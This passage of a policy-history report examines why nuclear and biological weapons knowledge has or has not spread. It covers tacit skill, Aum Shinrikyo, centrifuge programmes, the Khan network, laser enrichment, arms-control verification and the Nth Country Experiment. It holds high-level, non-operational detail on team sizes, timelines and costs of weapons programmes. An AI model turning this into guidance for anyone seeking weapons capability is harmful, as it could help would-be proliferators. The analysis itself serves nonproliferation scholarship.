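Los Alamos later traced the fault to a missing impurity, which the old raw material had contained and the modern process removed. The original workers had never known that it mattered and it was not in the files, so interviewing every retired worker would not have been enough. One of MacKenzie and Spinardi's sources had described this danger in 1987, writing that "we have never known enough about every detail" to specify everything important. Fogbank is usually told as a story about lost skill, but it also shows that a community can make something reliably for years without fully understanding why its method works.

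### Biological weapons programmes

The nearest equivalent for biology is *Barriers to bioweapons*, by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a political scientist at George Mason University. She used archives and interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists to argue that biological weapons are slow and expensive to develop and rarely perform as their sponsors hoped. Living organisms respond to small differences in handling, so the work depends heavily on experience.

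Ben Ouagrham-Gormley emphasises how a programme organises people. In a 2012 article, she argued that a programme can gather all the relevant information and experts and still fail if it does not get the experts to share what they know. The Soviet programme divided its huge staff among separate organisations, and its secrecy rules kept scientists from learning about work at other sites. General Groves had faced the same problem at Los Alamos and loosened his rules for senior staff.

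*Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, a case study of a former production plant in Kazakhstan, supports her argument. It concludes that money, recipes and equipment were not enough to make a militarily useful weapon, which also required skills the staff had built up through experience.

Iraq is her example of a smaller programme that had to hide. A covert team cannot easily ask outside colleagues for help or recruit openly, and its managers may hear about problems late. Iraq filled some bombs and missile warheads with biological agents before the 1991 Gulf War, but the military value of these weapons was doubtful.

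Iraq's nuclear programme is a useful comparison with its biological one because both had the same government and drew on the same pool of educated people. The nuclear programme's managers were very successful at buying foreign equipment, but MacKenzie and Spinardi report that a shortage of skilled staff still held them back. By 1991 the designers had produced at least five designs and settled on none. They also lacked enough fissile material for a single bomb. Iraq was short of expertise in both fields, yet it had biological weapons of a sort and no nuclear weapons, which suggests that scarce material was a greater obstacle to the nuclear programme than scarce expertise.

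Ben Ouagrham-Gormley sees knowledge as the main barrier in biology, according to George Mason University's (2024) summary of her interview on the podcast Hear This Idea. Her view is compatible with the usual view that biological knowledge is freely available, provided that the freely available part is civilian. She argues that even a thorough grasp of civilian work with dangerous organisms does not easily turn into the ability to make a weapon. She doubts that AI changes this, because new tools require their own expertise.

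Her interviews are valuable partly because so little material existed before them. According to a review published by the Arms Control Association, much of what outsiders now know about these programmes emerged only after 1991. Four scholars who discussed the book for ISSF, a forum on international security studies, thought its empirical work outstanding and praised the interviews in particular.

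Even so, her interviewees were describing events from decades earlier. Former Soviet scientists also had reasons to present their skills as rare, since Western governments were paying some of them not to sell those skills elsewhere. The Russian military's biological laboratories have stayed closed to outside researchers, so the interviews probably reveal more about the nominally civilian side. And the American and Soviet programmes did produce weapons that their armed forces accepted, though these cost more and worked less well than planned.

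### Poliovirus and Aum Shinrikyo

Kathleen Vogel examined a peaceful project, the synthesis of poliovirus at the State University of New York at Stony Brook. The scientists had published their method, and commentators took the result as a sign that anyone could now make a virus from a sequence. Vogel found that the team had relied extensively on practical know-how as well as written protocols. Jonathan Tucker, who describes her work in The New Atlantis (2011), distinguishes personal tacit knowledge, held by one scientist, from communal tacit knowledge, held by a team of specialists with complementary skills. Communal knowledge is harder to transfer because hiring one member of the team does not bring the skills of the others.

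Another team's much faster synthesis a year later weakens the argument from tacit knowledge, though perhaps not by much. That team consisted of leading genome scientists, so its success shows that experts can soon improve on other experts' work, but it is little evidence of what beginners could do. Vogel's later work shows the same gap in the evidence. NC State's *The Devil's in the Details*, a 2010s summary of one of her papers, reports that she does not think terrorists are ready to exploit synthetic biology, but finds that policymakers know too little about everyday laboratory work to judge the risk well.

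Aum Shinrikyo is the main case of a private group that tried to make biological weapons. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* calls the group's biological programme the most extensive that any non-state group is known to have run. Rosenau's *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (2001) asks why it failed despite impressive resources and dedicated staff. *Aum Shinrikyo*, by Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012), draws on accounts from key insiders. Researchers can no longer interview some of those insiders, because Japan executed thirteen members of the group in 2018, including Seiichi Endo, who had led the biological work.

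The cult chose its researchers from its own followers, who had to work in secret with few people to consult. Endo had trained in virology, but the programme mostly tried to use bacteria. In CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, said that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a properly trained chemist can follow a recipe.

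Aum's chemists made sarin, a nerve agent, and killed people with it in the Tokyo subway in 1995. They had the same leader as the biologists and worked under the same secrecy, so bad organisation cannot fully explain why the biologists failed. Danzig argues that biology itself demands more practice. But the chief chemist had a graduate education in organic chemistry, the field he was working in, and Endo had no comparable training in his. With only one chemical and one biological programme to compare, nobody can separate the difficulty of the subject from the luck of recruitment.

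The anthrax letters of 2001 also suggest that experience matters, in this case because an attack succeeded. The FBI concluded that the letters were the work of one scientist, who had worked with anthrax for years at the army's defensive laboratory at Fort Detrick. He died before any trial, and some scientists dispute the finding. If the FBI is right, one experienced insider managed what a wealthy organisation could not, and he belonged to a community the government had already vetted.

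### The size and openness of the two communities

The size of the nuclear community depends on who counts as a member. The FBI investigated more than 140,000 people in the first years of the 1946 Act, and anyone it approved could see some Restricted Data. Very few of them could design a weapon. One of MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviewees counted about fifty good designers in the United States in the late 1980s, down from a peak of about eighty around 1976. Another put the late-1980s figure nearer seventy. Dennis writes that there were only fifty even at the height of the Cold War, which conflicts with the estimate for 1976. All of these estimates are below a hundred, though they are personal opinions about who was good enough.

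Biology has no equivalent register, because nobody needs a clearance to study it. Its active researchers certainly far outnumber the fifty weapons designers. The American Society for Microbiology's journals alone received nearly 14,000 manuscripts in 2002, and Kevin Esvelt estimated that thousands of people have the training to make a virus from a published genome. Comparing those thousands with the fifty designers exaggerates the difference, though, because the designers had worked on actual weapons and most biologists have not. A fairer comparison would be between the designers and veterans of the old biological weapons programmes, or between the biologists and everyone with a degree in nuclear physics or engineering.

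The two communities differ more clearly in what happens to a skill after someone learns it. A weapons designer acquires it over ten years of supervised work inside a laboratory, and cannot publish it or demonstrate it to another employer. Only two American laboratories have hired people to design nuclear explosives. Someone who leaves loses access to the documents, codes and colleagues, and has no lawful way to teach outsiders. This keeps the skill inside the laboratories, but it can vanish when people retire, as the NNSA discovered with Fogbank. Los Alamos is still working on the problem. It has a huge archive of its weapons programme, but according to the laboratory, a staff member building its training system found that it "lacked a robust way to deliver the content", especially the classified part.

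Biologists, by contrast, spread skills over their careers. Doctoral students learn techniques from a supervisor and take them to the next laboratory, then to a company or another country. They publish their methods because their careers depend on publishing. Companies also turn difficult techniques into products. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. At first each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Now laboratories buy a machine and train people to use it. Manufacturers could sell that machine to thousands of customers, whereas nobody has had a commercial reason to make warhead design easier.

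Nuclear physics once spread in the same way. In the 1930s Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley published many papers on the cyclotron, a machine for accelerating particles, but people who had only read the papers often failed to build one. When Merle Tuve, an outstanding experimental physicist in Washington, wanted a cyclotron, he hired a Berkeley graduate to be sure of success. The subject depended on tacit skill as much then as it did ten years later, but Lawrence's students could take jobs wherever they liked. This suggests that clearances and restricted careers, more than anything peculiar to nuclear physics, kept weapons skill from spreading.

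The restrictions never covered everything useful to a bomb-maker. Reactor engineers learn how to handle nuclear materials and how neutrons behave in them. MacKenzie and Spinardi note that foreign cooperation on nuclear power made South Africa's engineers more competent while the country had a secret weapons programme. Civilian nuclear industries are a large part of the answer to a question raised in Physics Today: where did newer nuclear states find their workforce, if they had not hired unemployed Soviet weapons scientists?

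The United States stopped making biological weapons around 1970, roughly two generations ago, which is the span MacKenzie and Spinardi had in mind in their argument about uninvention. Few of the people who did the work can still be alive, and some of the American skill specific to those weapons may already be gone, without anyone having planned it. Over the same period, civilian biologists have made it far easier to grow, copy and alter organisms. A new programme would start with much better general skills than Fort Detrick had, but with hardly anyone left to teach the skills specific to weapons.

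## Comparisons across countries and technologies

State origin, scarce material and a small expert community can each be present or absent, which gives eight possible combinations. Nuclear weapons and biology cover only two of them. An explanation based on uranium alone fits both cases as well as one based on security clearances alone. To separate the causes, researchers need cases that have some of these features but not others, or cases in which one feature changed while the others stayed roughly the same.

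Uranium enrichment offers two tests of why nuclear knowledge proved controllable. The gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning machine that separates uranium isotopes, made fissile material much easier to produce. If scarcity of that material had been the main obstacle, many more countries should have built nuclear weapons afterwards. Later, a private company developed a way to enrich uranium with lasers, which tests whether a government can keep nuclear knowledge secret when it did not produce that knowledge.

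### Twenty centrifuge programmes

Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and former adviser to the State Department, studied how centrifuges spread. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014), he argues that nearly every state could now build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or export-controlled equipment. He draws on the history of twenty countries and on once-secret American and British government studies. He also interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran, according to MIT News' *3 Questions*.

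Kemp gives detailed figures in his chapter of Sokolski's *Moving Beyond Pretense*, published the same year. Fourteen of the twenty countries developed weapons-capable centrifuges without foreign assistance. Groups of ten to twenty engineers built prototypes in one to two years. Getting a basic design ready for mass production took 25 months on average, give or take 11. The early American and British teams never had more than fifteen technical staff and started with almost no relevant knowledge. Australia took almost six years, the longest on record, with a team that never exceeded six people.

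These times cover only the development of the machine. A country would still have to build and run a plant, and then design a weapon. *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* (Burr 2015) describes a 1960 study in which Union Carbide, the contractor that managed Oak Ridge, estimated how long different countries would need to start producing highly enriched uranium. The estimates were about five years for a country like Sweden, six and a half for one like Brazil, and eight for one like Egypt, which would also need an industrial country's help.

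Accounts of Kemp's work disagree slightly on the numbers. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, says in his review *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that thirteen countries succeeded alone, and MIT News counts 21 programmes instead of 20. A difference of one hardly affects the argument, but it does matter what counts as succeeding "alone".

Most of the countries that started programmes after 1960 worked from reports that the US government had published. Gernot Zippe, who wrote the reports, had helped develop the Soviet centrifuge as a prisoner after the Second World War. The Atomic Energy Commission later paid him to reproduce it in the United States. The Commission considered its own centrifuge research secret but released Zippe's reports between 1958 and 1960. According to Kemp, officials doubted the design's potential and found it inconvenient to classify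 a foreigner's work.

In 1960 and 1961, the United States, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed to classify centrifuge research, in what officials later called a "gentlemen's agreement". John McCone, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, doubted that the four governments could keep the technology secret but thought it was "worth trying". The basic design was already public, and within a decade nine countries had successful centrifuge programmes.

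This is probably the clearest case of published information helping countries obtain fissile material. It is uncertain how much protection the United States lost by publishing, because German and Dutch engineers had already learned the main ideas from former prisoners, and other capable teams might have worked them out.

The centrifuge also shows that restricting knowledge to a small cleared community is not enough to stop a technology from spreading. By late 1966, only 495 Americans had held clearances for centrifuge information, according to a government report that Burr published. About 20,000 had held them for gaseous diffusion, the older enrichment method, and over 500,000 for nuclear weapons information. Centrifuges spread anyway because reports on the technology were already in foreign libraries and other countries had their own engineers.

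Kemp's claim about "nearly all states" goes further than his cases support. Many of the twenty were rich industrial countries, such as Sweden, Italy and Japan. His list also includes Libya, although he says its programme never succeeded. Most of the poorer countries had outside help at some stage, from German engineers or a smuggling network run by A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, but Kemp believes most of them would have succeeded without it. Acton's *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology* adds that Brazil and India may also use centrifuges based on stolen designs. The case for poorer countries therefore depends less on their record than on a plausible prediction, which Kemp bases on improvements in machine tools, computers and published research since the 1960s.

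The cost estimates also differ widely. Kemp thinks the centrifuges for a small weapons plant might cost less than $10 million in 2012 dollars, while Acton puts the cost of developing enrichment on a meaningful scale at at least several hundred million dollars. Kemp's figure leaves out the building, piping and control systems, which he says may cost more than the centrifuges. Most states could find either sum if they wanted a bomb badly enough. Kemp says that even at his estimate, the work may be beyond loosely organised terrorist groups.

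### Why so few countries built weapons

Ten of Kemp's twenty countries with centrifuges never built nuclear weapons. The other ten are today's nine nuclear-armed states and South Africa, which later dismantled its weapons. Several of those ten used plutonium for their first weapons, so having centrifuges did not lead them to the bomb.

The timing supports Kemp's view that technology is no longer the main restraint. He told MIT News that the technical barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. Seven countries acquired nuclear weapons in the early Cold War, two in the late Cold War and one since. If technical difficulty had been the main restraint, the spread of weapons should have sped up as the difficulty fell, but it slowed.

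Kemp concludes that governments should pay more attention to why countries want nuclear weapons, especially threats to their security and the status the weapons bring. He thinks most countries that could build them have valued good relations with the United States and others more than the weapons. He does not want to abolish export controls, which he thinks still hinder the spread of better centrifuges and other routes to a bomb (Nextgov's *Expert*, 2014).

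He also sees the stigma attached to chemical and biological weapons as a useful precedent. A nuclear specialist is thus recommending something close to what the Biological Weapons Convention has had to rely on for fifty years because it has no inspections. The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme shows how badly stigma can fail as a restraint when a government thinks nobody will find out.

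Political restraint also depends partly on enforcement. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* argues that the threat of American sanctions deters countries that depend on the United States for trade or security from starting a nuclear weapons programme. On this account, sanctions look ineffective because governments impose them only on countries that the threat failed to deter. Since the late 1970s, only isolated, inward-looking regimes have started such programmes.

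Such a threat works only if a government expects to be caught, and Kemp's history suggests that it might escape detection. The Soviet Union opened its first centrifuge plant in 1957, and the United States learned of it only after the Soviet collapse. American analysts also missed China's early centrifuge work, and Iraq's programme became known only after the 1991 Gulf War. Plants that are easier to hide weaken the chokepoint, although IAEA safeguards still cover the declared ones.

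### Foreign help that slowed its recipients

If mostly isolated regimes still want nuclear weapons, their ability to run a large technical project matters. Montgomery's *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* cites research by the political scientist Jacques Hymans and others which found that regimes built around one leader seek nuclear weapons more often but succeed less. Hymans blames bad management, arguing that such rulers interfere with their scientists and damage the professional habits that a long project needs.

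Kemp accepts part of this. He told MIT News that a country must still know how to run a research programme, and that internal weaknesses seem to have limited Libya and possibly Iraq. Export controls can make such weaknesses worse. He expects these weaknesses to matter for only "a small subset of future proliferators", whereas Hymans sees a much more general pattern. But if the threat of sanctions has already deterred most of the better-run countries, that subset may include most of the countries still trying to build nuclear weapons.

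Poorly run programmes often look for short cuts abroad, which Montgomery argues can make their problems worse. His main example is Khan, who worked for a Dutch centrifuge contractor and stole designs in 1975 from Urenco, a British, Dutch and German enrichment company. Khan later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Many accounts treat his network as proof that nuclear knowledge had escaped control.

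The plans were incomplete and partly wrong, and Urenco had already abandoned the design. The plans also did not explain why Urenco's engineers had chosen particular materials and dimensions. Pakistan had been planning a simpler machine but switched to the stolen design, which was much harder to make. Montgomery cites Kemp's estimate that Pakistan took six years to complete its centrifuge, compared with an average of two for countries that developed simple machines themselves.

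The comparison probably overstates the harm. The two-year average comes largely from countries with more industry than Pakistan had in the 1970s, so Pakistan might have taken longer even with a simple machine. A better comparison would be with the project it gave up, but nobody knows how long that project would have taken. Pakistan also eventually built its bomb, using uranium from its centrifuges.

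Libya and Iran inherited the same difficult design and had to depend on foreign suppliers, and their purchases exposed them to detection. American and British intelligence knew by 2000 that Khan was shipping equipment to Libya, and in 2003 they intercepted a ship carrying parts they had tracked from the factory. The information they gathered about the machines later helped saboteurs disrupt Iran's enrichment, including with the Stuxnet computer virus. Montgomery considers the whole affair a success for non-proliferation.

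Braun and Chyba (2004), in *Proliferation Rings*, expected such trade to make nuclear weapons cheaper and quicker to acquire. They warned that if it continued unchecked, developing countries would eventually supply one another and make export controls irrelevant. The number of arsenals so far supports Montgomery. North Korea is the only country to have joined the nuclear-armed states since 2004, and its first test used plutonium, which did not depend on Khan. But governments shut the network down, so Braun and Chyba's forecast was never fully tested. Iran is also a doubtful success, because by 2015 its centrifuges, based on the design Khan had supplied, were a central issue in international negotiations.

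Countries that have received sensitive nuclear assistance have been more likely to acquire weapons than those that have not, so foreign help does not usually seem to slow countries down. Some of this difference may reflect determination, since a government that badly wants a bomb will look harder for help and also work harder on its own.

The kind of help seems to matter. Kemp thinks South Africa and Iraq received technically sound advice from experienced German engineers, and that this advice could have given them a useful centrifuge capability sooner. Khan's customers received drawings and parts, often without anyone who could explain them. This fits the evidence on tacit knowledge, and Montgomery expects similar obstacles to limit how much AI contributes to nuclear proliferation. But the German engineers also brought a better design, so their skill may not account for all the difference.

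### A private enrichment process

Laser enrichment is a direct test of whether nuclear knowledge can be kept secret only if it originates with a state. An Australian company, Silex Systems, developed the SILEX process, and Acton writes that the work appears to have begun as a purely private enterprise. The American government's own laser programme ran for 27 years and cost more than $2 billion before USEC, a company the government had created to run enrichment, abandoned it in 1999.

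In 2001, the US Energy Secretary declared privately generated details of the Silex uranium enrichment process to be Restricted Data, so US law can require secrecy for nuclear information even if the government did not produce it.

Governments became involved before Silex reached the market. The United States and Australia signed a treaty that allowed the company to transfer the technology, and USEC provided money. Silex wanted an American partner, which gave it a reason to accept American rules. Any company that hopes to profit from a new process also has reason to keep the details from competitors.

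Howard Morland's hydrogen bomb article also came from a private source, but his magazine wanted to publish it. The government had the same legal power in both cases but got cooperation in only one. Secrecy may depend less on whether a state produced the knowledge than on whether the people who have it gain from withholding it. Most academic biologists gain from publishing, while biologists in companies often do not.

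The timing of classification also helps explain why centrifuge and laser enrichment of uranium turned out differently, even though the same law covers both. Officials classified centrifuge research after publishing the basic design, but they classified Silex, the laser process, while the company still controlled the details. This does not prove that the secrecy has worked, because a foreign government that had stolen the details would have no reason to announce it, and the process may be too difficult for most countries to copy.

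Classification also left open the larger question of whether commercial success in the United States would encourage other countries to try laser enrichment. General Electric acquired the rights to Silex in 2006, and its joint venture with Hitachi applied for a licence to build a plant in 2009. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission said its only role in non-proliferation was to check how the company protected classified information. It left everything else to the executive branch, which did nothing, and the commission granted the licence in 2012. According to Acton, of the bodies with detailed knowledge of the process, only the company assessed the proliferation risk. Its assessment was reportedly seven pages long, including three pages of author biographies.

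### Telling weapons from civilian technology

The enrichment cases do little to explain why biology has no inspectors. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines arms control across 24 technologies, from machine guns to satellites. It starts from a trade-off in any inspected agreement. Inspectors must see enough to detect cheating, but a government will refuse inspections that would reveal too much about its other forces or industries.

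Two features of a technology shape this trade-off. The first, "distinguishability", is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses. It depends on the technology's physical features, how people develop and deploy it, and how quickly they could convert it to military use. A battleship looks different from a cargo ship, but many military drones look like commercial ones. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses are harder to tell apart.

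The second feature, "integration", is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When use is widespread, an inspector checking for one weapon will also see much that is unrelated to it. Agreement should be hardest when a technology is both widespread and hard to distinguish from its civilian version, because inspectors need close access and governments have strong reasons to refuse it.

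Rockets are a good example because the technology changed while the two main countries stayed the same. In the 1960s, Soviet space rockets and long-range missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. The United States demanded inspections of both, the Soviet Union refused, and talks on a missile freeze failed. By the early 1970s, the Soviet Union was putting missiles in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still used open launch sites. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed to limit missiles. Relations and satellite surveillance had also improved, but Vaynman and Volpe cite physical differences between the missiles and space rockets described in a 1971 American intelligence estimate.

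Their scores for nuclear, biological and chemical technology are as follows. They rate all three as having only narrow military uses.

| Technology and period | Easy to tell military from civilian use? | Civilian use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 1945–2020 | No | Narrow | Agreement with intrusive inspection |
| Biological, 1915–1953 | No | Narrow | Agreement covering a narrow range of activities |
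| Biological, 1953–2020 | No | Widespread | Agreement without verification |
| Chemical, 1850–2020 | No | Widespread | Agreement with intrusive inspection |

The explanation fits nuclear technology well. A centrifuge plant can make reactor fuel or weapons material, so inspectors need close access. But most countries have few nuclear sites, and inspecting them reveals little about the rest of the economy or the armed forces. Governments can therefore accept inspections they would refuse in thousands of ordinary factories and laboratories.

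Biology since 1953 fits the theory less well. Vaynman and Volpe split some technologies by period, which gives 29 cases, and they find strong support for their theory in 23. Five are neutral, and modern biology is the only one with moderate support, because countries agreed on a treaty even though it has no means of verification. The score for biology before 1953 is also questionable, since civilian use was already widespread then.

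Chemical weapons are a bigger problem for the explanation. Chemical technology has the same scores as modern biology in the table, yet the chemical weapons treaty has intrusive inspections. A large, commercial and widely dispersed industry therefore does not rule out inspection. Vaynman and Volpe group chemistry with nuclear technology, and biology with cyber weapons and drones.

One likely reason for the difference is that chemicals do not reproduce. A chemical plant, like an enrichment plant, can account for its ingredients and products by weight, even though reactions change them. On this view, inspectors mainly need material they can measure, whether or not it is scarce.

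Politics may matter as much as the properties of the organisms. The United States rejected the draft inspection protocol for biological weapons in 2001, and Vaynman and Volpe deliberately leave such choices out of their theory. With only one chemical treaty and one biological treaty to compare, nobody can say how much of the difference between them comes from the organisms rather than from government decisions.

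### Three ways to manage a sensitive technology

Acton's chapter belongs to *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, which he wrote with Elisa Harris and Herbert Lin to compare nuclear, biological and information technology. Adding information technology does little to separate the effects of the usual causes because, like biology, it has cheap equipment and a very large community, and governments have found it difficult to control. The volume is more useful for comparing the methods of control that each field allows.

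Acton describes nuclear technology as a military technology with peaceful uses, rather than the reverse. Governments still own, finance or license almost all of it, and few countries have the most sensitive parts. When he wrote, fifteen countries operated enrichment plants, reprocessing plants (which separate plutonium from used fuel) or both. Only seven had companies selling power reactors abroad.

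This has let governments use three strategies. They can develop a technology and refuse to share it, as the United States did with all nuclear technology from 1946 to 1954. They can sell it on condition that the buyer accepts inspections, as with power reactors. Or they can give it up and urge others to do the same, as the United States has mostly done with reprocessing since 1976.

The first two strategies work poorly in biology. A government cannot withhold a method that laboratories in dozens of countries already use, and it cannot make inspection a condition of selling fermenters when buyers can get them elsewhere without conditions. Giving up a technology is more realistic, because a government can decide what it funds. The United States came close to this in July 2026, when it ended federal funding for some pathogen research.

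Kemp credits the voluntary norm against reprocessing spent nuclear fuel with stopping several plants, although France, Japan and Russia continued. Most countries lost little by agreeing to the norm, since reprocessing rarely made economic sense. Countries threatened by a new influenza virus may find it much harder to give up research that they believe could help them prepare.

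## Deliberate tests with people: designing or producing from open sources

National programmes had to design a weapon and obtain the material for it at the same time, so their histories rarely show how hard each task was. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory tested the design task alone by asking young physicists who knew nothing about weapons to design an atomic bomb from published sources. About thirty years later the Defense Department ran a rough biological equivalent, building a small plant from commercial equipment and growing harmless bacteria in it.

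### The Nth Country Experiment

After France tested a bomb in 1960 and became the fourth nuclear power, American analysts began to speak of the "Nth country problem", meaning that an unknown number of states might follow. The Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, started its Nth Country Experiment in May 1964, five months before China's first test. *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) reproduces the participants' instructions. They were to find out whether a few well-trained people could design a credible nuclear explosive with modest effort and no classified information. The explosion had to be "militarily significant". Nobody defined that term beyond suggesting that a few such bombs should make a real difference to a small nation's foreign relations.

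The laboratory deliberately chose people who knew little nuclear physics. David Dobson had studied radioactive decay but had never taken a regular course in nuclear physics. David Pipkorn had worked on solids under high pressure. Robert Selden, who overlapped with Pipkorn for a while and then replaced him, was an expert on liquid helium. Selden had crammed as much nuclear physics as he could before his interview, and he found it strange that the interviewer did not mind how little he knew.

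The three physicists were inexperienced but abler than most. Officials later asked whether any three physicists could have done the work, and James Frank, the Livermore weapons designer who coordinated the technical correspondence, suggested they could not. He put the three in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates, according to the National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that collects declassified records.

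The physicists could use any unclassified source they found, as long as they recorded it. They worked inside the laboratory's fence and held Q clearances, because anything they designed would be automatically classified. The laboratory made them communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, so that colleagues could not give hints through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions" (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969, *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment*). Dobson and Selden also kept a list of possible leaks. Dobson once cut short a conversation when a colleague started telling him about thermonuclear weapons, and Selden left his desk when he heard someone next door mention a detonation. They concluded that they had seen no classified information except what they had written themselves.

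Livermore staff acted as the small country's support teams. The physicists could ask for a calculation or an experiment, and the staff would supply the result, using only methods available in the open literature. The staff answered exactly what the physicists asked. Frank compared them to a New Englander who confirms that a road goes to Boston without mentioning that the traveller is driving the wrong way. The physicists later said that much of the problem was finding the right questions. They also admitted that in the first year and a half they had postponed some requests and dropped others for fear of looking foolish.

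These rules made the task harder because the physicists could not explain and defend their ideas to experienced colleagues, which Frank thought was a vital part of design work. MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviewees said much the same about how designers acquire judgement. The rules also made the task easier because the physicists could rely on the answers they received. A real small country would have to train its own people to do the calculations and experiments, and some of the results would be wrong.

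### Three years and a harder bomb

The laboratory had expected the work to take a year. The physicists had a complete first design by December 1965, but they kept improving it and underestimating how long the improvements would take. They later wrote that they would have submitted a design at the earlier stage if they had known. They delivered a full report in December 1966, after about three person-years of mostly part-time work. They estimated that writing the report took about half a person-year, but Frank later said that documentation had taken almost half of the total. Depending on which estimate is right, the design itself took somewhere between one and a half and two and a half person-years.

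Their choice of material accounted for part of that time. The laboratory told them that their imaginary treasury could pay for only one fissile material, and they chose plutonium, partly because they found it a "more sophisticated, challenging, and hence appealing problem". Plutonium required a more difficult kind of bomb than uranium did, and they said they could have finished a uranium design much sooner. F. S. Eby and Lawrence Germain, the two Livermore physicists who reviewed the result, remarked that a real government might care more about quick results than about an appealing problem. If so, the experiment overstates how long a team of this quality would need to design a crude bomb.

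The physicists thought they had two advantages over wartime Los Alamos. They knew that a bomb was possible, and they could read the large literature on explosives, nuclear physics and reactors published since 1945. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) reports that Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme had supplied much of what they read. If that is right, some of the reactor science officials released in the 1950s also helped outsiders design a weapon.

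On 10 April 1967 the laboratory "tested" the bomb by telling the physicists what instruments would have recorded if it had been built and exploded. The committee held a party with a cake to welcome them to the nuclear club as its sixth member. Dobson and Selden then spent more than a year briefing officials at Los Alamos, the CIA, the State Department and elsewhere, in the style of a television news programme. Someone joked that their talk was "Unclassified-Restricted Data", because the law made it secret even though it came entirely from public sources.

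The physicists believed their atomic bomb was credible without a real test, but they saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without one. This agrees with the 1997 government reviewers' view that secrecy hinders advanced weapons more than first ones. But the physicists cautioned that they had been at a similar stage with the atomic bomb early in the experiment, and that more study might have changed their minds.

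### What the rest of the programme would cost

The physicists had instructions to assume that anyone could make any material into any shape. This left procurement and manufacturing out of the experiment, so a Livermore colleague, C. R. Henry, estimated their cost separately. He thought a plant that could produce five to ten bombs a year would need a staff of about 400. The major expense was plutonium. A reactor and its processing plants would cost about $60 million to build and about $10 million a year to run, in mid-1960s prices. The running costs included fuel and the salaries of several hundred more people.

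Three person-years is well under one per cent of the labour such a programme would use each year. That figure somewhat understates the design work, because it leaves out the time of the Livermore staff who did calculations for the physicists. Even if their time had doubled or tripled the total, design would still have been a very small part of the work. The Manhattan Project's accounts show the same imbalance, but Henry's estimate was for a programme without wartime haste.

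Production had also become much cheaper. Henry's estimate of sixty million dollars is less than a sixth of what the Manhattan Project spent at Hanford, even before adjusting for inflation, although Hanford was much larger and the first of its kind. He based his figures partly on the published prices of civilian power reactors, which companies were by then selling abroad. He called the estimate minimal and did not say how long the plants would take to build. A medium-sized country could have afforded the plants, but it would have had trouble hiding a reactor and hundreds of workers.

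### Whether the bomb would have worked

The Energy Department released part of the 1967 report in 1995. It withheld the entire reading list and the specific conclusions about whether the design was practicable (Burr 2003, *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns*). *No Experience Necessary* (Stober 2003) nevertheless presented the experiment as proof that newcomers could design a working bomb, and many later accounts have repeated that claim.

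Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, objected that the released pages do not support this. The physicists clearly believed in their design, but the surviving fragments of Eby and Germain's review are critical. Livermore's calculations, made with better computer codes, disagreed with two of the physicists' figures. The reviewers also wrote that the outcome was extremely sensitive to something the censors have deleted, and that confidence in the predicted yield therefore seemed unwarranted. Wellerstein found nothing in the report to suggest that anyone but the three physicists expected the bomb to perform as planned. He guessed that it would have yielded a few kilotons at most, far less than the Hiroshima bomb, though he called this a hunch.

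At first, the only evidence on the other side was what Dobson told journalists in 2003 about a conversation 35 years earlier. He said that after the last briefing Frank had taken him and Selden aside and told them the bomb "would have made a pretty impressive bang". He recalled Frank putting it on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima, a phrase Wellerstein called too loose to mean much.

Two documents that the National Security Archive published in January 2025 also describe the experiment's result. In one, Robert Fulton, a State Department official, invites colleagues to a briefing and calls the result "a workable nuclear weapons design". Fulton had already heard the briefing once, so he was probably repeating what Livermore had told him. The other, a transcript of the team's briefing in 1968, is stronger evidence. In the introduction, Frank tells the audience that the experiment used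 only unclassified sources and succeeded, and that both facts are unclassified.

Frank had edited the critical review, so he knew its objections when he said this. His statement contradicts Wellerstein's earlier impression, formed from the 1967 report alone, that only the physicists themselves believed in the design. It does not settle how large the explosion would have been, because the laboratory never defined a militarily significant yield. It seems most likely that the reviewers doubted the predicted size of the explosion but not that there would be one, which would make the review compatible with Frank's statement. The deletions are not evidence either way, since officials would have had reason to withhold a verdict on the design whether it was good or bad.

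Even Livermore's best calculations could have been wrong, as its two failed tests in 1953 had shown. Those bombs were new designs, while Wellerstein thinks the three physicists were roughly reproducing the bomb dropped on Nagasaki, which was known to work. Copying an old idea would have been sensible for a country that only wanted a few bombs.

Nautilus goes too far in the other direction when it concludes that any country with a library, machined metal and electronics could design a nuclear weapon. One team did so on paper, but its members were exceptionally able, and one of the world's best weapons laboratories did their calculations.

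The experiment is also poor evidence about terrorism, though it is often cited for that. Wellerstein points out that a terrorist group could do terrible damage with a much smaller explosion than a state would want, and would have little reason to attempt such a complicated design. Selden, who went on to a career in weapons work, thought in 2003 that a technically skilled terrorist group with a lot of resources could certainly make a bomb. Few groups have both the skill and the resources.

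### A student's term paper

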